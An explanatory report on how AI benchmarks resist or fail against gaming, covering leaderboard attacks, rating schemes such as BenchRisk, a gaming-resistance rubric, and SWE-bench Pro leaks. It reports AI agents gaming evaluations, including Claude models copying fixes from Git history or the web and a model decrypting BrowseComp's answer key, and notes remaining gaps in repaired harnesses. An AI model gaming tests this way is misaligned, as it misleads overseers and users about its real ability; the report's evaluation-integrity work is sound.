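ARC Prize faced a similar question in June 2026 and refused to send its puzzles. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it began storing all prompts and answers for 30 days, even for customers whose agreements normally barred it from storing anything. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse shows up only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt to see if one works. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations.

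This broke ARC Prize's rule that companies must not keep test data. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests and said it would post results if it could get them without handing over the questions. Other evaluators also held back private prompts.

In September Anthropic relaxed the policy after complaints from business customers. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that eligible customers could use the new Fable 5.1 with no data stored until a system for keeping data in their own cloud storage was ready. Anthropic said it had never meant to train on business customers' data. ARC Prize's results page now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 but gives no test dates. Fable 5 still has no ARC-AGI-3 score.

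Thirty days of restricted storage seems much less risky than giving a developer the solutions. But ARC Prize couldn't check what happened on Anthropic's servers, and it couldn't make the questions secret again after a leak. Applying the rule to every company also meant ARC Prize didn't have to judge which ones deserved an exception. But the rule meant that, for a while, nobody could compare one of the strongest models available with its rivals on that test.

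### Questions with a date

A refreshed test needs less trust. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected programming problems from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and labelled each with its contest date. The first year's collection had 511 problems. An evaluator counts only the problems that came out after a model's training cutoff, or after the model's release if the developer hasn't published a cutoff.

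Some models ranked differently on LiveCodeBench's new problems than on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval. A small DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+, ahead of Google's Gemini Pro, but it scored 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems, well behind Gemini Pro. The model may have overfit to HumanEval, though LiveCodeBench's contest problems are also harder and more varied.

Scores from different periods, or windows, are hard to compare because the mix of problems changes. Suppose a model solves 80% of easy problems, 30% of medium ones and 5% of hard ones. In a window with 40% easy, 40% medium and 20% hard problems, it scores 45%. If the next window has 30% easy, 40% medium and 30% hard problems, the same model scores 37.5%.

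Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. If the 511 problems were spread evenly over the 13 months, about 160 fell in the later window, and the standard error of the 8.2-point drop is about 4.4 points. Contamination, harder problems and chance are all plausible explanations.

The fairest comparison tests every model on problems from the same period, starting after the latest training cutoff. Jain and colleagues mostly used problems from September 2023 onward, which left 349 of the 511 problems. Adding a model with a later cutoff shortens the period. At the same pace, three months of contests would supply about 120 problems, and a score near 50% would have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Evaluators also have to rerun older models on the new set of problems, which they can't do if the developer has withdrawn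 them.

Dates don't prevent runtime lookup either, since people post solutions online after a contest.

### Learning the answers from the scores

Even if the answers never leak, an entrant can sometimes infer many of them from the published scores. Suppose a test has 100 true-or-false questions, and the leaderboard will score any number of submissions. An entrant who knows nothing about the subject sends in 100 random answer sheets. About half will get 50 or more right, and the answers on those sheets are slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The entrant then submits a new sheet with the most common answer to each question among those sheets. This sheet will get about 70 right, though the same entrant would still average 50 on 100 new questions.

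In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) tried this attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers. Scores became badly inflated under Kaggle's usual method, which reports every score almost exactly. The final submission did no better than chance on another 8,000 answers that the leaderboard didn't use.

One remedy, the Ladder algorithm, publishes an entrant's new error rate only when it is clearly lower than their previous best.

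1. Choose a margin η, such as 1 percentage point. There is no best error rate yet, so any first submission counts as an improvement.
2. When a submission arrives, calculate its error rate on the hidden answers.
3. If this is lower than the published best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, show the old best again.

With a margin of 1 point, a published best error rate of 30% changes only when someone submits answers with an error rate below 29%. An entrant whose error rate is 29.4% sees 30%, and so does one whose error rate is 45%. Because each improvement must exceed 1 point, the published figure can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions arrive. Entrants learn very little from every other reply, so random guesses are much less useful.

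Blum and Hardt prove that, after *k* submissions on a test with *n* answers, a suitable margin very probably keeps the difference between the published best and the true best within a constant times

(log(*kn*)/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>

With Kaggle's method, the attack can produce an error that grows like √(*k*/*n*). If a test has 4,000 answers (*n*) and submissions (*k*) rise from 1,000 to a million, the Ladder's bound grows by about 13%, while √(*k*/*n*) grows 32-fold. In practice, the error under Kaggle's method stops growing once the attacker has nearly every answer.

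The Ladder's guarantee is loose. For 4,000 answers and 1,000 submissions, the full version of the theorem rules out only errors above roughly 22 points, even with the best margin. The Ladder did much better in the simulated attack, with only a slight bias. It also seems to do honest entrants little harm. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, a version that sets its margin automatically gave almost the same ranking as Kaggle's method.

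The Ladder's protection weakens if one entrant has many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The 27 private variants that Meta entered on Chatbot Arena would pose much the same problem if each counted as a separate entrant. The Ladder also doesn't stop someone from solving the questions by hand.

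### What live voting can't stop

Chatbot Arena has no answer key to memorise, and most of its prompts are new. But its voters choose the answers they like, so a developer can raise a model's ranking by tuning it to their tastes, as Meta did with its customised Llama 4. Live voting also didn't prevent the private testing and unequal access to data that Singh and colleagues documented.

Supporters of a model can also rig Arena's vote if they recognise the model from its answers, even though its name is hidden. Suppose a model has 3,000 honest votes and wins half of them. If its supporters add 100 dishonest wins, its win rate rises to 51.6%, which adds about 11 points to its Arena score. LMArena estimates the same gain from 50 private tests. The site would have to detect the rigging from voting patterns, because it has no answer key to check votes against.

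Truong and colleagues also think developers can optimise for Arena's formula for turning votes into ratings, because it is fixed and public. They would make it private. That would probably do more harm than good, because outsiders could no longer recompute the ranking from the published votes, and developers could still tune their models to please voters without knowing the formula.

### The case for open tests

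Some researchers would publish everything and deal with contamination by continually adding questions. Truong and colleagues, who disagree, report these researchers' argument that hiding any part of a test makes bias harder to spot and favours whoever has special access. The FrontierMath dispute supports this argument, since the developer with the most obvious interest in the problems had access to them while almost everyone else did not.

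A few tests can be public without giving away answers, because nobody knows the answers yet. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes one made of unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a computer can check. The first model to solve a problem can't have memorised or looked up the solution, though later models could if someone publishes it. Such problems are hard to devise, and a set of them may not yield a simple percentage score.

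The best argument for making ordinary tests public is that outsiders can find broken tasks only if they can read them. If 5% of a private test's answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and anyone who sees only the scores will assume it failed the hardest questions. On SEAL, outside researchers can't check results or study the questions models got wrong. Scale AI, which runs SEAL, also sells training data to AI developers, so an independent check would be especially valuable. Three outside academics review ARC Prize's testing policy, but not every result.

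Creators of private tests can get some of the benefit by letting a few independent experts read the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and by publishing the questions after retiring them. Publication comes too late for buyers who have already relied on the scores. But if the creators have saved the models' answers, they can remove the broken tasks, recalculate the old scores and check whether the ranking changes.

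## Turning the evidence into a rating

A rater may have found that a benchmark's questions are public, that one model can recite some of them, and that the grader has a weakness. To compare benchmarks, the rater has to turn such findings into ratings consistently. Several published schemes rate benchmarks, but few measure resistance to gaming. Some rate the precautions that a benchmark's creators took, and others calculate a rating from models' scores.

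### How BenchRisk awards points

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed scheme, BenchRisk, which is adapted from NIST's method for assessing risks to computer systems. It is built on failure modes, which are ways a benchmark could mislead someone who uses it to make a decision. The researchers built up a list of 57 failure modes as they worked through the documentation of 26 benchmarks. They also listed 196 mitigations, or precautions against particular failure modes.

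Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1. Below 0.25 it would do only minor damage, while near 1 it could make the benchmark useless immediately and permanently. Every failure mode also starts with a likelihood of 1, the worst case. Risk is severity times likelihood. A precaution cuts the severity, the likelihood or both by a fixed share, and the benchmark earns points equal to the risk removed:

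points = (severity × likelihood before) − (severity × likelihood after)

One failure mode is that developers can run the benchmark an unlimited number of times, which lets them tune a model against it. Its severity is 0.8 and its starting likelihood is 1, so the initial risk is 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, restricts on-demand testing. Under BenchRisk, this restriction cuts the likelihood by 0.7, to 0.3. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points for the reduction. WinoGrande, a public test of common sense, has no such restriction and earns no points for this failure mode.

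The effects of precautions against the same failure mode multiply. If AILuminate added another precaution that halved the likelihood of that failure, the likelihood would fall from 0.3 to 0.15 and the remaining risk to 0.12, for a total of 0.68 points. The extra precaution would add only 0.12 points, though on its own it would have added 0.40.

BenchRisk adds up the points within each of five dimensions and rescales the totals so that 100 means no known risk remains. Comprehensiveness measures whether the test covers what it claims to, and intelligibility measures whether users will understand the results. Consistency concerns random variation in the scores, and correctness concerns bias. Longevity, the dimension closest to gaming resistance, concerns how well the benchmark holds up over time, for instance as developers train for it.

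The severities and the effects of precautions are expert estimates, and nobody has measured them. If restricting test runs cut the likelihood by 0.5 instead of 0.7, AILuminate would earn 0.40 points for that precaution instead of 0.56.

### What the longevity score rewards

| Benchmark | Longevity | Mean of the five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI, private puzzles | 52 | 61 |
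| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 40 |
| MMLU | 11 | 40 |
| ARC-AGI, public puzzles | 9 | 49 |
| GPQA | 5 | 43 |
| WinoGrande | 4 | 51 |

Of the 26 benchmarks, only AILuminate and the private ARC-AGI set score above 28 for longevity, and half score 5 or less. A benchmark can have a high mean score despite low longevity. WinoGrande has the third-highest mean, mainly because it scores 86 for consistency. A rating of gaming resistance should therefore use the longevity score rather than the mean.

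The two ARC-AGI entries consist of the same kind of puzzle, and their scores on the four dimensions other than longevity are identical or within 7 points. The private set scores 43 points higher on longevity because of its secrecy and the rules of a competition.

McGregor and colleagues don't treat a low longevity score as a sign of poor design. Most of these benchmarks come from academics, whose field encourages them to publish their data so that others can reproduce the results. AILuminate has a different purpose and a strong reason for secrecy. It uses a language model to judge whether answers are safe, and a developer with a copy of that judge could get a perfect score by filtering out every answer it would mark as unsafe.

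Longevity still isn't quite the same as gaming resistance, since BenchRisk's worked example puts one gaming risk, a leaked judge, under correctness. BenchRisk is also little help with agents that look up answers or tamper with the grader. Its 26 benchmarks include no coding-agent test such as SWE-bench, and the researchers left failures specific to simulated environments for later work.

A more basic problem is that the longevity score adds up points across failure modes. Suppose a benchmark has ten equally severe failure modes and its creators completely fix nine. It scores 90. But if the remaining one lets a model read the answer key, a model that finds it can get every question right. In BenchJack's attacks on coding benchmarks, one flaw in shared grading code was often enough to do this. McGregor and colleagues themselves cite the Anna Karenina principle, that success requires many conditions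 to hold while failure requires only a few. They report each benchmark's lowest dimension score as well as its mean, which helps, but within the longevity score a high total can still hide a serious gap.

### How far to trust a BenchRisk score

To see whether different people would reach the same scores, five of the researchers separately applied BenchRisk to BBQ, a test of social bias. For each of the 196 precautions, they decided whether BBQ's creators had taken it. All five agreed on 117, one disagreed with the rest on 33, and they split three to two on 46. Two raters picked at random would agree on about 79% of the precautions.

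Raters would often agree even if they were guessing, and Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. If *P* is the observed agreement and *P*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*P* − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. McGregor and colleagues report 0.53, which they call moderate. That figure implies that chance alone would produce agreement about 56% of the time. Outsiders would probably agree less, since these five raters had helped develop the scheme. BBQ is also easy to rate for longevity, where it scores 0. Raters may disagree more about a benchmark with partial protection, such as Humanity's Last Exam, which has a private question set. For the published scores, two reviewers discussed each benchmark until they agreed, which should catch some simple errors.

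Agreement between raters can be much lower than this. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders check what 29 documents disclosed about their evaluations. Their agreement on individual items, measured with a related kappa, ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. A single coder repeating the work reached 0.84. The two coders disagreed mostly about when an item applied, and less about what a document stated. A rating scheme therefore needs clear rules for when each criterion applies.

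A longevity score should also predict how long a benchmark stays useful. McGregor and colleagues could check this for only seven benchmarks, which were at least a year old and reported a human baseline. Between 2019 and mid-2024, scores on the private ARC-AGI set rose more slowly than scores on the other six. This fits the prediction, because ARC-AGI is well protected, but its puzzles may simply have been harder for the models of the time. The researchers say the sample is far too small to support a conclusion.

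In their larger study, Akhtar and colleagues found that saturation was most consistently linked to a benchmark's age and number of questions. But saturation isn't evidence of gaming, so neither study tests gaming resistance directly. A better check would compare longevity scores with measured inflation, such as the gaps between scores on old benchmarks and their twin tests. That would require twins for many more benchmarks.

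BenchRisk may have missed a problem with the private ARC-AGI set. Over four years of competitions, entrants ran about 10,000 evaluations on the set, and ARC's creators suspect that the entries overfit. BenchRisk had a failure mode for unlimited runs but none for runs that are limited but very numerous. McGregor and colleagues have proposed adding one.

The BenchRisk researchers also don't plan to ask benchmark creators for evidence to support their statements. They scored most benchmarks from public documents but expect the creators' own assessments to replace these scores. They argue that creators know about precautions that outsiders can't see, and that a statement in a research paper is no better supported than one made directly to BenchRisk. The point about papers is fair, but creators benefit from a high rating, and a contract can stop them from disclosing a weakness, as happened with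 OpenAI's access to FrontierMath. The researchers do plan to have creators confirm that they haven't undone a precaution, for instance by sharing the data with a paying partner. A rater should record whether anyone outside has checked such a statement.

Some of BenchRisk's researchers disclose that they also helped create AILuminate, the top-rated benchmark. The list of failure modes came partly from problems they had while building AILuminate and its predecessor, so the scheme may suit AILuminate especially well. They also acknowledge that the order in which they examined benchmarks could bias the scores, in some ways for the early ones and in other ways against them.

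### Schemes that rate something else

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) rates how well a benchmark's creators built and documented it. It scores 24 benchmarks on 46 good practices, from defining the ability being tested to naming a contact person. A benchmark gets 15 points for fully following a practice, 10 for partly following it, 5 for only mentioning it and 0 otherwise. An average of 10 or more within a group of practices counts as reasonably good.

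A few of the practices BetterBench scores guard against contamination, such as adding a marker string or encrypting the questions. But it also gives points for making the questions and scripts available, so a private benchmark can lose points for secrecy, which BenchRisk rewards. Reuel and colleagues define "gameability" much as this report defines gaming resistance, but they don't score it, listing it instead among considerations that depend on context or that outsiders can't easily verify. McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between BetterBench and BenchRisk scores, even though Reuel worked on both schemes.

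**The Benchmark Health Index** measures whether a benchmark still separates models and whether developers use it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, calculated it for 158 benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026:

index = 0.326*D* + 0.357*A* + 0.316*I*

- *D*, for discrimination, combines the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range with the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the scores.
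- *A*, for anti-saturation, measures the room left for improvement. Four-fifths of it is 1 minus the average score, with stronger models counting for more, and the rest projects the average score 30 days ahead.
- *I*, for impact, is the square root of the share of models that report a score on the benchmark, again with stronger models counting for more.

Humanity's Last Exam has *D* = 0.661, *A* = 0.630 and *I* = 0.771. Its index is 0.68, the highest of the 158.

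None of the three parts detects inflation, and uneven inflation can even raise *D*. Suppose ten equally able models all score 50% on a test, and five of them then train on leaked answers and rise to 70%. The number of pairs that differ goes from 0 to 25 out of 45, and the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles goes from 0 to 20 points, but these differences only reflect which models saw the answers. *A* would fall because the average score has risen, but if scores on a new benchmark are still low, they can be inflated a lot before that fall matters. BrowseComp ranks fourth even though Claude Opus 4.6 found and decrypted its answer key.

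Zhu and colleagues checked that the index gives low values to seven benchmarks widely considered saturated (average 0.225) and high values to five in current use (average 0.605). This check is partly circular because they chose the second group for its continued use in recent reports on leading models, and *I* also measures how many models report a score.

**Benchmark²** measures whether a benchmark's results fit with other tests and with model size. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, ran 11 models on 15 benchmarks and combined three measures:

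quality = 0.3 × (*C* + 1)/2 + 0.3*S* + 0.4*K*

*C* is the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1) between the benchmark's ranking of models and the rankings from other tests in the same field. *S* measures how spread out the scores are. *K* is e<sup>−12*v*</sup>, where *v* is how often a smaller model gets a question right and a larger one from the same family gets it wrong. If that happens in 5% of comparisons, *K* is 0.55.

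AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, came first with a quality score of 0.79 (*C* = 0.52, *S* = 0.74, *K* = 0.85). The competition took place before any of the 11 models came out, so some could have trained on its problems, and the formula wouldn't necessarily penalise that. If a whole family of models trained on the same leaked problems, the larger ones would probably memorise more of them, which would keep *K* high. Very hard tests also get an inflated *K*. The weakest model scored 0 on AIME, so it could never beat a larger one on any question.

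*C* can penalise the wrong test. If four of five mathematics benchmarks have leaked to the same models, those four will rank models similarly, and the clean benchmark will lose points for ranking them differently. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that judging benchmarks by other benchmarks could be circular, but point out that *S* and *K* don't depend on other tests.

*The Measure of All Measures* proposes another set of formulas, which measure the hardness, separability and diversity of a benchmark's questions. Schemes like these can help a rater weed out tests that no longer separate models before assessing the rest for gaming resistance.

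### Yes-or-no flags and marks out of ten

*800+ Leading AI Benchmarks* (Ermut, 2026) rates contamination resistance as true or false. It marks a benchmark true if it has a meaningful defence, such as a hidden question set or regular new questions, and false if it is a fixed public dataset that has been online for years. This is practical for a list of 809 entries, but some tests fit neither description well. For example, Humanity's Last Exam has a hidden set, but the 2,500 questions behind most published scores are fixed and public.

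"True" also covers less than it seems to, because keeping the questions private only keeps the questions themselves out of the training data. Angulo and colleagues distinguish four other routes by which answers can reach a model. Training data may contain the document a question's author drew on, the outcome the question asks the model to predict, or many questions with the same pattern. The model may also find the answer during the test. For example, a set of medical questions may be private while the published case reports they are based on are in the training data.

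Other ratings rest on someone's overall impression. Dataku's *The state of AI benchmarks in early 2026* (2026), an anonymous review of 20 benchmarks, gives Chatbot Arena 10 out of 10 for resistance to gaming because its prompts are new and people judge the answers. Yet Meta's private variants and customised Llama 4 had exposed serious weaknesses in the site a year earlier. GPQA Diamond gets an 8, partly because its questions are supposedly well guarded, though Soofi S's developers accidentally trained on paraphrases of them. The reviewer lists general methods, such as contamination testing, but no rule for turning the findings into marks, so a reader who knows about the private variants can't work out how many points to deduct for them.

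| Benchmark | BenchRisk longevity (0–100) | Benchmark Health Index (rank among 158) | Dataku, resistance to gaming (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 1 | not rated |
| MMLU | 11 | 126 | 3 |
| HumanEval | 6 | 113 | 3 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 140 | 2 |
| HellaSwag | 5 | 142 | 2 |

Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU have the same longevity score but are 125 places apart on the Benchmark Health Index. Both score low on longevity because anyone can download the tests and practise on them. Humanity's Last Exam ranks far higher on the index because models had much more room to improve on it and more models have reported scores. Someone who took the index as a measure of trustworthiness would therefore trust Humanity's Last Exam most, even though it has very little protection against gaming.

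### A rubric for gaming resistance

The rubric below draws on the audits, test designs and rating schemes covered so far. Nobody has validated it, and the cut-offs are judgement calls. The rubric has seven lines, each worth 0 to 2 points.

| Line | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of questions | Questions and answers are public | Part of the content is private, or model companies receive private questions during tests | Only the tester has the questions, or they are newer than the model's training data |
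| Reachability of answers | The model can find answers in the files or on the web | The tester blocks known sources and reviews transcripts | The model has no access to anything that contains the answers |
| Strength of grader | An agent can score well without doing the task, or voters' tastes decide | The method is sound, but some answer keys or tests are wrong | The grader has withstood a deliberate attack, and experts have checked the tasks |
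| Limits on submissions | Developers can test as often as they like | The tester limits runs, but developers choose which scores to publish | The tester limits runs and publishes every score |
| Renewal | The questions never change | New versions appear occasionally | New questions arrive on a schedule |
| Independence of the tester | The developer tests its own model | An outside tester has financial or data ties to developers | An outside tester has no such ties |
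| Measured inflation | An audit found a large effect | A partial or old audit found a small effect | A recent audit of current models found a small effect |

A rating applies to one way of running the benchmark. Two people should score the lines independently before comparing their scores, and write down the evidence for each score.

A line with no evidence should be marked "unknown", which the disclosure form by Angulo and colleagues also allows. An unknown line could be worth from 0 to 2 points, so the total becomes a range.

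One open route to gaming can be enough to inflate a score, so total points shouldn't decide the rating alone. A benchmark rates low if any of the first three lines scores 0, unless measured inflation scores 2, in which case it rates medium. A high rating requires at least 11 of the 14 points and no zeros. Everything else is medium. An unknown line counts as 0 when applying these rules. The total is still useful for ordering benchmarks with the same rating. Chatbot Arena rates low unless a recent audit finds little inflation, because voters' tastes decide the result even when the prompts are new.

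Every rating needs a date, and six months is a reasonable limit for rechecking it. SWE-bench Pro, for example, lost its standing within months of OpenAI recommending it. A rater should also redo the rating after a leak, a change of harness or the release of a model much better at searching.

### Humanity's Last Exam, rated on 5 December 2026

This rating is for a score on the 2,500 public questions that a developer has measured itself, with web search turned on.

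**Exposure of questions: 0.** Anyone can download the questions and answers, and the exam's private set doesn't protect a score on the public one.

**The exam's rating for reachability of answers is 0.** Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, gave 149 medical questions from the exam to Tongyi Deep Research, an open search agent. For three of them, the agent opened a page that contained both the question and the answer. It did so for about a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older and widely copied set of medical exam questions, so the exam's rating may get worse as copies of the exam spread.

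The exam is rated 1 for **strength of grader**. A model compares a short final answer with a key, which leaves little room for a wrong answer to pass. But the key isn't fully reliable. *HLE-Verified* (2026) lists several types of defect in the exam, including incorrect or incomplete reference answers and questions that omit information needed to solve them.

**Limits on submissions: 0.** A developer can run the public questions as often as it likes and publish the best result.

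Humanity's Last Exam scores **0 for renewal** because it has no regular supply of new questions. Its creators invited the public to report errors, replaced the flagged questions and finalised the set on 3 April 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*.

**Independence of the tester** gets 0 points because the developer ran the test. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created the exam, according to Epoch AI. A run by Scale AI would get only 1 point, because the company sells training data to AI developers.

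The exam's rating for **measured inflation** is 1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that answers and other benchmark material found online inflated scores by up to 4% on its biology and chemistry questions. The figure appears to be the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its accuracy on the 77 for which its searches returned no suspicious sites (20.8%). This is weak evidence of inflation. The agent got 16 of those 77 questions right and 21 of the other 72, a difference of 8.4 percentage points with a standard error of 7.1, so chance could explain it. The two groups may also differ in difficulty, and many of the suspicious sites were Hugging Face or GitHub pages that didn't reveal an answer.

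The three questions with an exposed answer are a better guide. They added at most 2 points to the agent's score, assuming it would have got all three wrong without help. Because the sample is small, the true share of such questions could be as high as about 6%. The detection method may also miss some cases, since on another medical test it found 83% of the leaks that human reviewers had identified. A lead of less than 6 points between two models with web access is therefore doubtful, even ignoring what either model memorised in training.

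The total is 2 out of 14, and the rating is low.

If an independent tester ran the same questions offline, reachability and independence would each score 2. The search study didn't test for memorised answers, so a rater without another audit would have to enter "unknown" for measured inflation. The total would be 5 to 7, but the rating would still be low because the questions and answers are public. The exam's creators could raise the rating to medium by testing current models on the private set and showing that they score about as well there as on the public questions.

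## Coding benchmarks whose answers could be looked up

Every public task in SWE-bench Pro requires a change that an open-source project has already made, so the answer is on the web before the test begins. The benchmark's creators tried to keep models from memorising those answers in training, but agents found them during the test. Several groups have since blocked access to the answers and rerun the tests, and their results show how much a ranking can depend on lookup.

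### Five months as the recommended test

Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in 2025 as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. According to Verdent's *What is SWE-bench Pro*, it has 1,865 tasks from 41 code repositories, of which 731 are public, 858 held out and 276 private. Most published scores cover only the public tasks. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE bench Verified benchmark is contaminated* cites varied codebases and restrictive licences as features meant to make the test resistant to gaming. Scale AI hoped the licences would discourage companies from training on the code, but they can't stop an agent from opening a project's web page during a test.

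Models that scored about 70% on SWE-bench Verified got only about 23% at first on the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified over contamination and faulty tasks and told developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that this recommendation lasted five months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July, withdrew it. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had audited the tasks to see what the scores meant. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had two groups review these separately.

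In the first review, AI agents ran the tests and studied the surrounding code, which helped them judge whether a competent programmer could work out what a task's description left out. A researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed their own opinion before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

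OpenAI found four kinds of fault. Two were familiar from SWE-bench Verified: tests that require details the description doesn't state, and descriptions that leave out whole requirements. The third is misleading descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description asked for one space but the hidden test expected two. The fourth is tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1%.

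The best score was suspiciously high for a test with this many faults. By the agents' count, 23.3% of the tasks (27.4% minus 4.1%) had faults that could make a correct solution fail. If nobody could pass those tasks without inside knowledge, the highest score without it would be 76.7%, yet a model had scored 80.3%. A lucky guess would probably pass some of the faulty tasks, but a model that copies the project's original fix will pass even a badly described task, because the project's developers wrote the tests for that fix.

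### The fix was in the container

Each SWE-bench Pro task runs in a container, a packaged copy of the project with everything needed to run it. The containers included the project's full Git history, a record of every change to the code, including changes made after the task's starting point. An agent could list those later changes, find the one that fixed the bug and copy it. An agent with web access could also get the fix from GitHub, where the projects publish their code.

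The leak was already known before July. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of it posted on the benchmark's own GitHub page in 2025, before OpenAI recommended the test. Other evaluators had dealt with the same problem elsewhere. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup with no network access and no history after the date of the bug report.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, a nonprofit distinct from the government's CAISI) collected transcripts in which agents used both routes. The repaired setup in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* moves the project's history to a hidden folder, gives the agent a new history with a single entry, and restores the original for grading. It also blocks five GitHub addresses. CAIS warns that stronger models may find other ways to game the test. The hidden folder is still in the agent's container, and many sites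 other than GitHub host copies of public code.

CAIS also ran all models in one plain command-line harness, and two leading models switched places. GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.7% to 53.4% on their developers' figures, but Claude Opus 4.6 led by 56.7% to 50.5% in the common harness. Lookup probably explains little of this reversal, because GPT-5.4 still scored 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex harness with the fixes in place, so most of its drop came from the change of harness.

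Other benchmarks had the same problem as SWE-bench Pro. In May 2026, the coding company Poolside reported that models could look up answers to some degree on all four agent benchmarks it used. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that Poolside removed the leaked history, sent the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers, and found no significant cheating in its own models' runs.

### Datacurve's accusation and its own benchmark

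The most widely reported evidence came from Datacurve, a startup that sells training data for coding models. In May 2026 it published an analysis of SWE-bench Pro runs together with a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 read the fix from the project's history in more than 12% of the runs Datacurve reviewed. These cases made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. The rate was about 1% for Gemini models, and Datacurve found no cases for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

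A summary of a talk by a Datacurve engineer, Shi (2026), in *DeepSWE*, describes the same 25% and 18% as rates of attempted lookup. The two accounts can't both be right, but the first fits better with Opus 4.6's reported pass rate. If 12% of all runs made up 25% of passes, Opus 4.6 passed about 48% of its tasks, close to the 53.4% that Anthropic reported.

Datacurve also says that SWE-bench Pro's graders passed 8% of wrong solutions and rejected 25% of right ones in its audit. These figures deserve less trust because, according to the summary of Shi's talk, Datacurve's later technical report describes its audit results as disagreement between the test programs and a judge. Some of the disagreements may be the judge's mistakes rather than the tests'.

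DeepSWE is designed so that its answers can't be looked up. Datacurve had programmers write 113 new tasks for 91 active projects instead of collecting past bug fixes, and it never submitted the solutions to those projects. The reference solutions average 668 lines of code. According to Epoch AI, agents have no internet access, and each configuration attempts the full set four times.

New tasks can be faulty too. Five days after DeepSWE's release, Kim ran each of the benchmark's 113 reference solutions through the tests for its task (*Auditing DeepSWE*, 2026). All 113 failed at first, but only because Kim's machine lacked a piece of software. Once that was fixed, four still failed. The check took less than an hour and cost under a dollar, so any benchmark's creators could afford to run it before release.

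Datacurve revised the benchmark in June. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) describes the same tasks with a safer setup, in which the agent submits its code for grading in a fresh container. The company also removed some unreliable tests. It searched the projects for public code resembling the solutions and found none, so this kind of lookup probably didn't affect the original scores.

Scores still changed by a few points for most of the ten configurations that Datacurve ran on both versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash rose more, from 28% to 37%, and overtook Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fell from 32% to 30%. GPT-5.5 at its medium effort setting gained 6 points and passed two other configurations. The order at the top stayed the same. Since these changes came from repairs to the harness and tests and from ordinary variation between runs, a rater should hesitate to blame lookup just because scores change when a test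 is revised.

### Cursor's experiment

Cursor measured how many points models gained by looking up answers. It ran the same models first with access to the lookup routes and then with those routes blocked. Jain presents the results in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*.

Cursor first had an AI auditor read all 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-bench Pro at "max" effort. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the solution passed. It judged that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs. The agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of all runs, and took it from the project's history in 9%.

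Some agents had noticed clues that the problem was old. In a task about `jq`, a tool for processing data, the container held a version released after the bug was fixed. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug, concluded that someone had already fixed it, and searched for the fix. That is sensible for a programmer, but it means the task no longer tests whether the agent can fix the bug itself. Another agent found a web page that showed the hidden tests and the reference solution.

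Cursor then built a stricter harness. It replaces each project's history with a single entry until grading, and blocks internet access except to approved sites where agents can install software packages. This may leave a small gap, because those sites can carry a later release of the same project with the bug already fixed.

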